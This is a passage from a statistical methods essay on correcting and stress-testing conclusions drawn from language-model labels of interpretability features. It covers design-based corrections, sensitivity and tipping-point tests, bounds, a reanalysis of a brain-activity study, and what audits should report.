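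TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested these methods on simulated datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had human codes. Each dataset had two correlated predictors. In the simulations where the classifier measured a predictor, the two together explained only 10% of the variation in the outcome.

| What the classifier measured | Errors | Accuracy | Labels as they are | Methods that recovered the true value |
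|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Unrelated to the outcome | 72% | Biased towards zero | Regression calibration, multiple imputation, likelihood |
| Predictor | Related to the outcome | 74% | Wrong sign | Multiple imputation, likelihood |
| Outcome | Unrelated to the predictors | 72% | Biased | Likelihood |
| Outcome | Related to a predictor | 73% | Severely biased | Likelihood |

In the second row, errors had a correlation of only −0.17 with the part of the outcome that the predictors didn't explain, but this reversed the sign of the estimate. With few human codes, regression calibration was nearly as bad as no correction. Multiple imputation worked but used the automatic labels less efficiently than the likelihood method did. Human codes alone gave the right answer on average in all four simulations, though less precisely.

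The researchers also tested a correction by Zhang that requires only a published confusion matrix. It remained biased even in the first row when the coded sample was small compared with the dataset. This matters to anyone reanalysing another team's audit, who may have only the matrix.

The likelihood method failed to remove all the bias when the error model left out a relevant variable, and its intervals became less reliable when one category was rare. It also assumed normally distributed outcomes. When errors were differential, its estimates became biased as the simulated outcomes became less normal. The effects of individual features are likely to be far from normally distributed, since a few may be hundreds of times larger than the rest. An auditor would need to specify a more suitable distribution or use a method that doesn't require one.

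### Corrections that rely on random sampling

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) and prediction-powered inference work however the labeller errs, because they rely on the random selection of coded features.

Egami and colleagues introduced DSL in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The auditor first trains a simple model on the coded features to predict the human code from the label and other known properties. Call its prediction for feature $i$ $g_i$. Each feature then gets a corrected value

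$$\tilde{T}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{c_i}(T_i - g_i)$$

Here $T_i$ is the human code, $S_i$ is 1 if a coder classified the feature and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the chance that the feature would be chosen for human coding. To avoid overfitting, the model that predicts a feature's code must not have been trained on that feature.

Suppose a feature's prediction is 0.16 and its chance of being coded is one in fifty. Its value is 0.16 if it is not coded, 42.16 if the coder says it is style, and −7.84 if the coder says it is not. These numbers make no sense for a single feature, but on average they equal the human code that the feature would have received. This is true even if the prediction $g_i$ is badly wrong, because a poor prediction only makes the values noisier.

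DSL was originally a correction for outcomes, such as whether a feature concerns style, given how often the adapter steers it. Across 18 text classification tasks, it had low bias and its intervals had close to the intended coverage. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a version for predictors. For an audit that has measured every feature's effect $e_i$, the same corrected values give the mean effect of a category:

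$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{T}_i e_i}{\sum_i \tilde{T}_i}$$

Replacing $\tilde{T}_i$ with $1 - \tilde{T}_i$ gives the mean for all other features.

Kluger and colleagues use an even simpler recipe, called predict-then-debias, which works for misclassified predictors, outcomes or both:

1. Estimate the difference from the labels of the uncoded features.
2. Estimate it from the labels of the coded features.
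3. Estimate it from the human codes of the same coded features.
4. Add the third estimate to the first and subtract the second.

In the example with strong features, both label-based estimates would be about −1.1 and the human-coded estimate would be about 0. The corrected difference is −1.1 + 0 + 1.1 = 0, the correct value. To get the interval, the auditor redraws the features with replacement, say 2,000 times, repeats the steps each time and takes the middle 95% of results. If coders classified whole groups of similar features together, the auditor must redraw whole groups too. This method also requires every feature to have some chance of being left uncoded, so an auditor who codes all the strongest features should treat them separately and apply the correction to the rest.

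The fourth step can add more noise than it removes. A tuned version therefore multiplies the two estimates from labels by a factor that the auditor chooses to minimise the variance. For the share of style features, the best factor is about 0.66, which leads back to the predictive-value estimate of 24%. Here are the margins of error for the example with a true difference of 2, with 400 human codes in every case:

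| Method | 2,000 features | 40,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Human codes alone | ±0.98 | ±0.98 |
| Regression calibration | ±0.86 | ±0.41 |
| Predict-then-debias, untuned | ±1.01 | ±0.90 |
| Predict-then-debias, tuned | ±0.85 | ±0.81 |

With 2,000 features, the tuned version is as precise as regression calibration and doesn't assume non-differential error, so there is little reason to avoid it. With 40,000, the choice is harder because regression calibration halves the margin of error, but only by assuming that mislabelled features have the same average effect as the rest of their true category. The tuned version can't get much more precise without more human codes.

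Kluger and colleagues ran seven experiments with real data on proteins, house prices, tree cover and incomes. In each, they repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 500 to 1,000 had accurate measurements and the rest had machine predictions. Uncorrected estimates were sometimes off by a third or more, often too far from zero. Corrected estimates were centred on the right value, and their 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time or slightly more.

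An unbiased estimate that is noisy enough can be further from the truth than a biased one. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared DSL and prediction-powered inference across different numbers of expert codes and found a trade-off between bias and variance. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) summarises their results as showing that DSL is often more efficient, though this varies by setting.

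The main differences between the methods are:

| Method | Corrects | Allows differential error | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inversion | Shares | No | Recall and specificity that apply to all features |
| Regression calibration | Predictors | No | Coded features that represent the rest |
| MC-SIMEX | Predictors or outcomes | Not in its usual form | Known error rates and the right curve |
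| Multiple imputation | Predictors, less reliably outcomes | Yes, for predictors | A good model of the missing codes |
| Likelihood | Predictors or outcomes | Yes | Good models of the errors and effects |
| DSL | Outcomes, and predictors in later versions | Yes | Known chances of selection |
| Predict-then-debias | Predictors, outcomes or both | Yes | Known chances of selection |

For most audits with individual effects, I would start with the tuned version of predict-then-debias. It mainly requires a random sample, which the auditor controls.

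### Label probabilities

A labeller can also give a probability for each category, which keeps the uncertainty that a single label would discard. For feature 4127 ("to be honest" in a film review), it might answer 55% alignment and 45% style.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether this extra information helps. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give category probabilities for news sentences, online comments and protest reports, and compared these with a single label, the most probable category in the same answer. They used both the probabilities and the labels as outcomes in regressions, with and without correction from a small human-coded sample, and repeated the sampling 2,000 times.

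With correction, probabilities gave lower error than labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with only five without it. Relative to labels, they reduced error by 3.4% to 20.8% with a correction in the style of prediction-powered inference and by 0.6% to 4.1% with one in the style of DSL. This works as long as the probabilities carry some information that the labels lack. They don't have to be accurate, because the human codes correct them.

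Some of the other results are less encouraging. These are the typical errors in percentage points for the 450 human codes in the protest data, using the single labels:

| Model | Uncorrected | Untuned prediction-powered style | DSL style | Human codes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.98 | 5.21 | 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.47 | 5.34 | 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.41 | 5.40 | 4.40 | 5.19 |

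The untuned correction was slightly worse than ignoring the model, which matches the arithmetic in the previous example. The uncorrected labels had the lowest error. A good labeller can have so little bias that correcting it with a small sample adds more error than it removes. On the news sentences, however, the uncorrected probabilities from Qwen3-32B had an error of 16.8 points, and correction reduced it to about 10. An auditor can't know in advance which case applies, and an uncorrected estimate has no valid interval.

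Asking for probabilities takes an auditor almost no extra effort. The gains may be different for feature explanations than for news and comments, but the corrections remain valid even if the probabilities are useless.

### Repeated labels without human codes

If there are no human codes, the auditor could label every feature twice and use one set of labels to correct the other. Economists call the second set an instrument. The corrected difference is

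$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L_2, e)}{\mathrm{Cov}(L_2, L_1)}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two labels. If their errors are independent, the two sets agree only to the extent that both reflect something real about the features. The denominator therefore measures how much of the variation in $L_1$ is signal.

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) proposes a version that needs no second measurement of the same unit. It splits the data at random into two halves, matches each unit in one half with the most similar unit in the other, and uses the matched unit's label as the instrument. In simulations with 20,000 documents, moderate noise and a true coefficient of −2, this reduced the typical error from 0.68 to 0.17. In a reanalysis of German parliamentary speeches, most estimated effects of gendered language grew by 50% to 100%.

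The method fails when the labels share errors, because the formula counts a mistake that also appears in the matched unit as signal. Canen and Enamorado simulated this by disturbing the prediction model, so that the same disturbance affected every document in a dataset. The typical error was then 0.92 with the instrument and 1.01 without it.

Language models are likely to share errors in this way. Suppose the labeller from the earlier example, where the true difference is 2 and the observed difference is 1.07, sorts the same features twice. The corrected difference is still 1.07 if the second run repeats the first exactly, and 1.23 if 5% of the labels change. An auditor might take the small correction as evidence that the labels were nearly perfect.

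Independent errors don't solve the problem either when labels are yes or no. In this example, the formula would give a difference of 3.2 units instead of 2. Canen and Enamorado define the true measure as the labelling model's average output, which here is 0.75 for alignment features and 0.125 for others. The formula therefore divides the 2-unit difference by 0.625, the gap between those averages, to get the change for a full step from 0 to 1. To convert this to the difference between true categories, the auditor would need to know the labeller's recall and specificity, which requires human codes.

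Repeated labels can therefore remove random variation between runs, but not a consistent misreading. Coding even 100 features by hand would be more informative.

### What human codes cannot correct

Every correction that uses a coded sample estimates what the auditor would have found if the human coders had classified every feature. In the Gemma 2 audit, one author read the explanations, so the 24% figure estimates the share of features that author would have classified as style from their explanations. If an explanation is wrong, the correction reproduces the error. Coding from the passages that activate each feature, as described earlier, would make the corrected estimate apply to the features themselves.

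Coders' own mistakes are easier to deal with. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* adds a second random sample inside the first. One person might code 300 features, and a panel might then settle the correct codes for a random 100 of them. In the DSL formula, the auditor replaces $T_i$ with

$$H_i + \frac{A_i}{a_i}(T_i - H_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is the first coder's answer, $T_i$ is now the panel's answer, $A_i$ is 1 if the panel reviewed the feature, and $a_i$ is the chance of review, in this case one third. Each mistake the panel finds counts three times, to represent the mistakes in the features it didn't review. This correction doesn't remove mistakes that the panel members share.

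A more serious obstacle for many audits is that these corrections need an outcome for each feature. Ferrao and colleagues switched off 1,889 features together and recorded a rise in loss of 0.75. The corrected share implies that the larger model has about 3,900 style features, but the rise in loss from switching off all of those features cannot be estimated by reweighting the 300 human codes. The closest substitute is to redraw the set and repeat the ablation.

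The alternative is to ablate a random sample of features one at a time. This would require very precise measurements, since the average rise in loss per alignment feature in the smaller model was 0.0000045 and the published losses have two decimal places. The corrected result would also describe only single features, whose effects may not add up to the effect of the whole category.

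## Testing and reporting how much label error a conclusion can bear

Most of the corrections in the previous section need an outcome for every feature and a random sample of human codes. An auditor who lacks one or both can still find out how wrong the labels would have to be before the conclusion changed.

### How often labelling choices change a conclusion

The best evidence on this comes from social science. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. The researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 language models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

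The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human codes showed none. Where the human codes did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in another 4%. The 31% is the average of the 26% and 36% error rates. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% error rate of random labels.

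A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this share to 70%.

Agreement between human coders didn't predict how often the labels led to wrong conclusions. In one task, even labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions 50% of the time. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold.

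The researchers also tried 21 ways of using human codes to reduce the risk. Adding human codes to uncorrected labels left the false-positive rate at 30% to 38%, instead of the intended 5%. The best statistical correction brought it down to about 5%, but corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. This trade-off is hard to avoid because a corrected interval is wider and so includes zero more often, whether or not there is a real difference. With 1,000 human codes, the lowest overall error rate (about 20%) came from using only the human codes.

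The 31% is not an estimate for interpretability audits. In these studies the groups were known exactly and the labels were the outcome, whereas in an audit the labels define the groups. The models are also old. The researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which probably made the task easier than labelling features. But conclusions about larger differences were more reliable, and some audits report very large differences. In audits too, a reasonable choice of model or prompt can change a conclusion, even when the agreement score is good.

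### Variation that ordinary intervals leave out

An ordinary confidence interval reflects the limited number of features but not the choice of labeller. Messing separates the two. Leaving out most of the interaction terms, the variance of an average over $N$ features, $V$ prompts and $M$ labelling models is

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{feature}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{feature}\times\text{model}}}{NM}$$

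Adding features shrinks only the terms that contain $N$. In the earlier regression example, the uncorrected difference between alignment features and others had a standard error of 0.21 with 2,000 features. With 40,000 features, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the ordinary interval would narrow from ±0.42 to ±0.09. If estimates from different labellers have a standard deviation of 0.30, an interval that includes this variation would narrow only from ±0.72 to ±0.60, so the ordinary interval would greatly overstate the larger audit's precision.

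Messing found this pattern in real data. On a safety benchmark where language models judge other models' answers, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and differences in how judges treated particular items accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a negligible effect. In the safety data and a second application on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In a third dataset, of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, ordinary 95% intervals based on 2,000 matches contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

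Wording has a small effect only when the prompts give equivalent instructions. In a multiple-choice test, prompts accounted for about 3% of the variance. Including one prompt that did not ask for a letter as the answer would have raised that share to 70%, because many of the responses were cut off.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show that switching language models can change a published result. They reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools, which had found an effect of 0.44 using trained graders' scores of pupils' essays. Eight language models scored the same essays with the same rubric. All eight gave a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) gave a fairly modest estimate, while the model whose estimate was closest to the original effect had a correlation of only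 0.65. In a second reanalysis, of economic news on Russian state television, some models reversed the original finding.

All eight estimates in the school trial were below the graders' 0.44. The range of the models' estimates may therefore not contain the right answer, and averaging them would not have produced it in this trial.

### Relabelling with choices fixed in advance

The first test is to label every feature again with other models and prompts, rerun the analysis with each set of labels and report all the results. The variations that Camuffo and colleagues recommend for checking a labeller's consistency also work here, as long as the prompts differ only in how they word the codebook, because a changed definition would create a different category.

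A few combinations of prompt and judge give most of the benefit. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts with eight runs each would raise that multiple to 120 and reduce the error by only another 5%. Labelling cost roughly $20 in the Gemma 2 audit, so nine rounds would cost about $180, plus the computing time for the extra ablations.

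Auditors should choose the combinations before seeing any results. Otherwise, they can keep trying prompts until one gives the answer they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Researchers register the prompts, the analysis and a list of eligible models, then use the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune the prompts to it beforehand.

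They tested the rule on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. One was to detect AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other was to judge whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, about 73% of the false findings on one model disappeared on the next. In their own preregistered experiment, six of seven false findings disappeared. The wait for a new model need not be long, since six eligible models came out between the registration in March 2026 and the paper in June.

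For an audit, the registration would include the codebook, the exact prompts, the ablation procedure, and what happens if a model gives unusable answers. It wouldn't catch every false finding, since about a quarter persisted when the model changed, and a bad explanation or an ambiguous codebook can mislead a new model as easily as the previous one.

### Dropping doubtful labels and flipping others

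A second test is to drop features with low-confidence labels and repeat the analysis. A cut-off of 80% would remove feature 4127 if the labeller gave its "alignment" label only a 55% chance of being correct. The auditor should first check in the validation sample that confident labels agree with the human codes more often. If they don't, dropping the low-confidence features won't lower the label error rate.

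Dropping features can also change what the auditor is measuring. In the earlier example, removing the 100 strong features that the labeller put under "other" would eliminate the false difference between categories but also halve the average effect in both. The auditor should report how many features were dropped and how large their effects were.

The third test is to flip labels at random, at the rates estimated from the validation sample, and see how often the conclusion changes. Suppose an auditor has ablated 200 features one at a time:

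| Label | Features | Effect of each | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 60 | 4.9 |
| | 95 | 2 | |
| Alignment | 100 | 3 | 3.0 |

The auditor concludes that style features have larger effects on average. If each label has a 7% chance of being flipped to the other category, the average difference shrinks from 1.9 to 1.6, and the conclusion reverses in only about 4% of rounds.

Randomly flipping labels is a weak test. Like the simple way of redrawing categories, it adds new errors to the old ones, so the auditor learns only whether the finding would survive worse labels of the same kind. If the original errors created the difference, random flips will not reveal that.

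Now suppose that the five strong features are also hard to interpret, and that each of their labels has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the rate for the rest stays at 7%, the conclusion reverses in about two-thirds of rounds, even though the expected share of wrong labels rises only from 7% to 8%. As with redrawn categories, the auditor needs separate error rates for strong and weak features, or should at least show what happens when the strong ones have a much higher rate.

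### Finding the tipping point

An auditor who doesn't know those error rates can look for the smallest set of wrong labels that would reverse the conclusion. In the example, the quickest way is to remove strong features from style one at a time. The result depends on where they really belong:

| Strong features wrongly labelled style | Average for style | Average for alignment if they belong to neither category | Average for alignment if they belong there |
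|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.34 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 3.78 | 3.00 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 4.66 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 5.19 |

Two wrong labels are enough to change the conclusion if the mislabelled features belong to alignment, and four are enough if they belong to neither category. A labeller with 98% precision could make both errors or neither, and the confusion matrix from an ordinary validation sample would be unlikely to show which.

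A tipping point of two features identifies the labels that matter most, but it doesn't mean that the conclusion is likely to be wrong. Having two people code the five strong features from their activating passages would take a few minutes and would help more here than coding hundreds of others.

Missed features have a tipping point too. If the labeller missed style features that have no effect, 64 of them would bring the style average below 3.0, and recall would be 61%. Such low recall is plausible, since the labeller in the Gemma 2 audit found only about 40% of the larger model's style features.

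The procedure is slower if the auditor has ablated only whole categories. The auditor then starts from a rough ranking of features by influence, moves the top few out of the category and repeats the ablation.

### Bounds when error rates are uncertain

Sometimes the auditor knows only that precision is within some range, perhaps because the validation sample is small. In 1995, Horowitz and Manski showed how to bound an average when a limited share of the data comes from the wrong population. Applied to features, the idea is to consider the most extreme selections of correct labels. If precision is $p$ and the $n$ labelled features have effects sorted from smallest, $e_{(1)}$, to largest, $e_{(n)}$, the average effect $\mu_{11}$ of the correctly labelled ones satisfies

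$$\frac{1}{pn}\sum_{i=1}^{pn} e_{(i)} \;\le\; \mu_{11} \;\le\; \frac{1}{pn}\sum_{i=n-pn+1}^{n} e_{(i)}$$

The left-hand side assumes that all the wrong labels are on the strongest features, and the right-hand side assumes that they are all on the weakest.

Suppose the precision of the style labels in the example is somewhere between 85% and 95%. The average effect of the true style features could be as low as 2.0, if the wrong labels include all five strong features, or as high as 5.4, if precision is 85% and all 15 wrong labels are on weak features. The alignment features all have an effect of 3, so their average is 3.0 whichever labels are wrong. The data therefore don't settle which category has the larger average.

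If coders confirm that the five strong features are style, the bounds narrow to between 5.1 and 5.4. Five human codes are therefore enough to decide the comparison, at least for the features that the labeller found. To include features that the labeller missed, the auditor would also have to set a range for recall and add the weakest or strongest candidates from outside the category.

Molinari extended this kind of reasoning in 2008 to categories with misclassified members. The researcher states what is known about the error rates, and the method gives every set of category shares consistent with it. For a yes-or-no category, the calculation can be very simple. The labeller classified 11.5% of the larger Gemma 2 model's features as style. From the sizes of the validation groups, precision is probably between 68% and 96%, and the share of style among the remaining features is probably between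 12% and 21%. Taking both at their lowest and then both at their highest gives

$$0.115 \times 0.68 + 0.885 \times 0.12 \approx 0.18, \qquad 0.115 \times 0.96 + 0.885 \times 0.21 \approx 0.30$$

The true share is therefore between 18% and 30%, compared with the earlier estimate of 24% (interval 20% to 28%). The bounds are wider than that interval because they allow both rates to be at the same extreme.

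Bounds are often too wide to support a conclusion either way. Wide bounds are still useful because they show that any narrower answer depends on an assumption about which features are mislabelled, and the auditor can then state that assumption.

### The tests in a study of brain activity

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran several of these tests on feature categories. They used features from two language models to predict brain activity in eight people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into five categories: semantic (meaning), syntactic (grammar), lexical (the form of words), prediction (the model's uncertainty about the next word) and other.

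In GPT-2 XL, semantic features alone predicted brain activity almost as well as all features did (a correlation of 0.285 compared with 0.304). Ablating them reduced prediction accuracy more than twice as much as ablating random features with the same total activity. The main finding was that different kinds of semantic feature (such as emotional or spatial ones) predicted activity in roughly the brain regions that earlier neuroscience had linked to them, with a correlation of 0.72 between the expected and observed maps.

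Two graduate students who were not authors checked GPT-4's labels on 500 features, 100 from each category. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 and 14% disagreement, but their published confusion matrix doesn't match these figures. It shows that the students confirmed 82 of the semantic labels, 86 syntactic, 84 lexical, 79 prediction and 62 other, or 393 in all. That is 21% disagreement and a kappa of about 0.73. Weighting the categories by their real sizes lowers the disagreement to 19%. The reported figures may describe agreement between the two students, although the paper compares the 14% with GPT-4's errors.

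The difference matters for the flipping test. Guo and colleagues reassigned 5%, 10% and 20% of labels to random other categories:

| Labels flipped | Variance that only semantic features explain | Correlation between expected and observed brain maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.044 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.58 |

They conclude that the results hold at error rates well beyond those observed, but according to their own matrix, the highest rate they tested is about equal to the observed one. The ranking of categories still seems safe against random errors, since the second-ranked category, syntactic features, reached only 0.011. But the test flipped labels independently of how well a feature predicts brain activity, so it could not reveal a bias like the one in the invented example.

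For the relabelling test, Claude 3 Opus labelled 200 features using the same prompt template. Its kappa with GPT-4 was 0.84, or about 87% agreement. Guo and colleagues reported this agreement but did not rerun the analysis with a full set of new labels. The two models agreed more often than GPT-4 and the students did (79%). This would be very unlikely if the models' departures from the human codes were unrelated, so the models probably share some mistakes.

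Dropping features whose labels had a confidence of 0.8 or less kept 78% of the features and hardly changed the results. The semantic correlation was 0.288 and the correlation between the maps was 0.71. The paper doesn't report whether the students agreed with the confident labels more often, so it is hard to know how much more accurate the labels in this subset were.

A more demanding check replaced the original semantic subcategories with ones based on people's descriptions of objects. The correlation between the expected and observed maps fell to 0.54 but remained significant. The check matters because the brain map depends on the subcategories, and the agreement figures cover only the five main categories.

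Overall, the tests give good support to the claim that features labelled semantic best predict brain activity. They are less informative about the causal claim, because none of the label tests repeated the ablation.

### What an audit should report

The mismatch in the brain study is visible only because Guo and colleagues published their matrix. According to MCML (2026), a machine learning research centre in Munich, a panel of 80 experts has developed a general standard, GUIDE-LLM, for reporting how behavioural and social scientists use language models. An audit of features needs some further details so that a reader can redo the correction:

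- The codebook, the full prompts, the exact labelling models and settings, and every combination that the auditor tried.
- A file with each feature's index number, explanation, label and confidence, along with how often and how strongly it is active.
- Every human code, including "mixed" and "cannot tell", with the feature's chance of selection and a note of what the coder saw.
- The confusion matrix as counts, with all categories in one table, and a separate table for agreement between human coders.
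- The effect of each feature if the auditor measured it. Otherwise, the loss for each ablation with enough decimal places to calculate ratios, and code that can ablate a different set.
- The results of every relabelling, the tipping point, and who checked the features that determine it.

Readers can often spot an unsupported category claim without redoing the analysis. One sign is a conclusion that uses a narrower or more familiar word than the codebook does, such as "honesty" for a category that also includes violence and planning. Other signs are a single agreement score reported without counts, and human codes based only on the explanations that the labeller also read.

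Robustness tests provide little information about errors on influential features if the auditor flipped labels only at random, or relabelled a sample without repeating the ablation. Readers have the most reason for caution when a few features supply most of a category's effect and nobody has checked their labels by hand.
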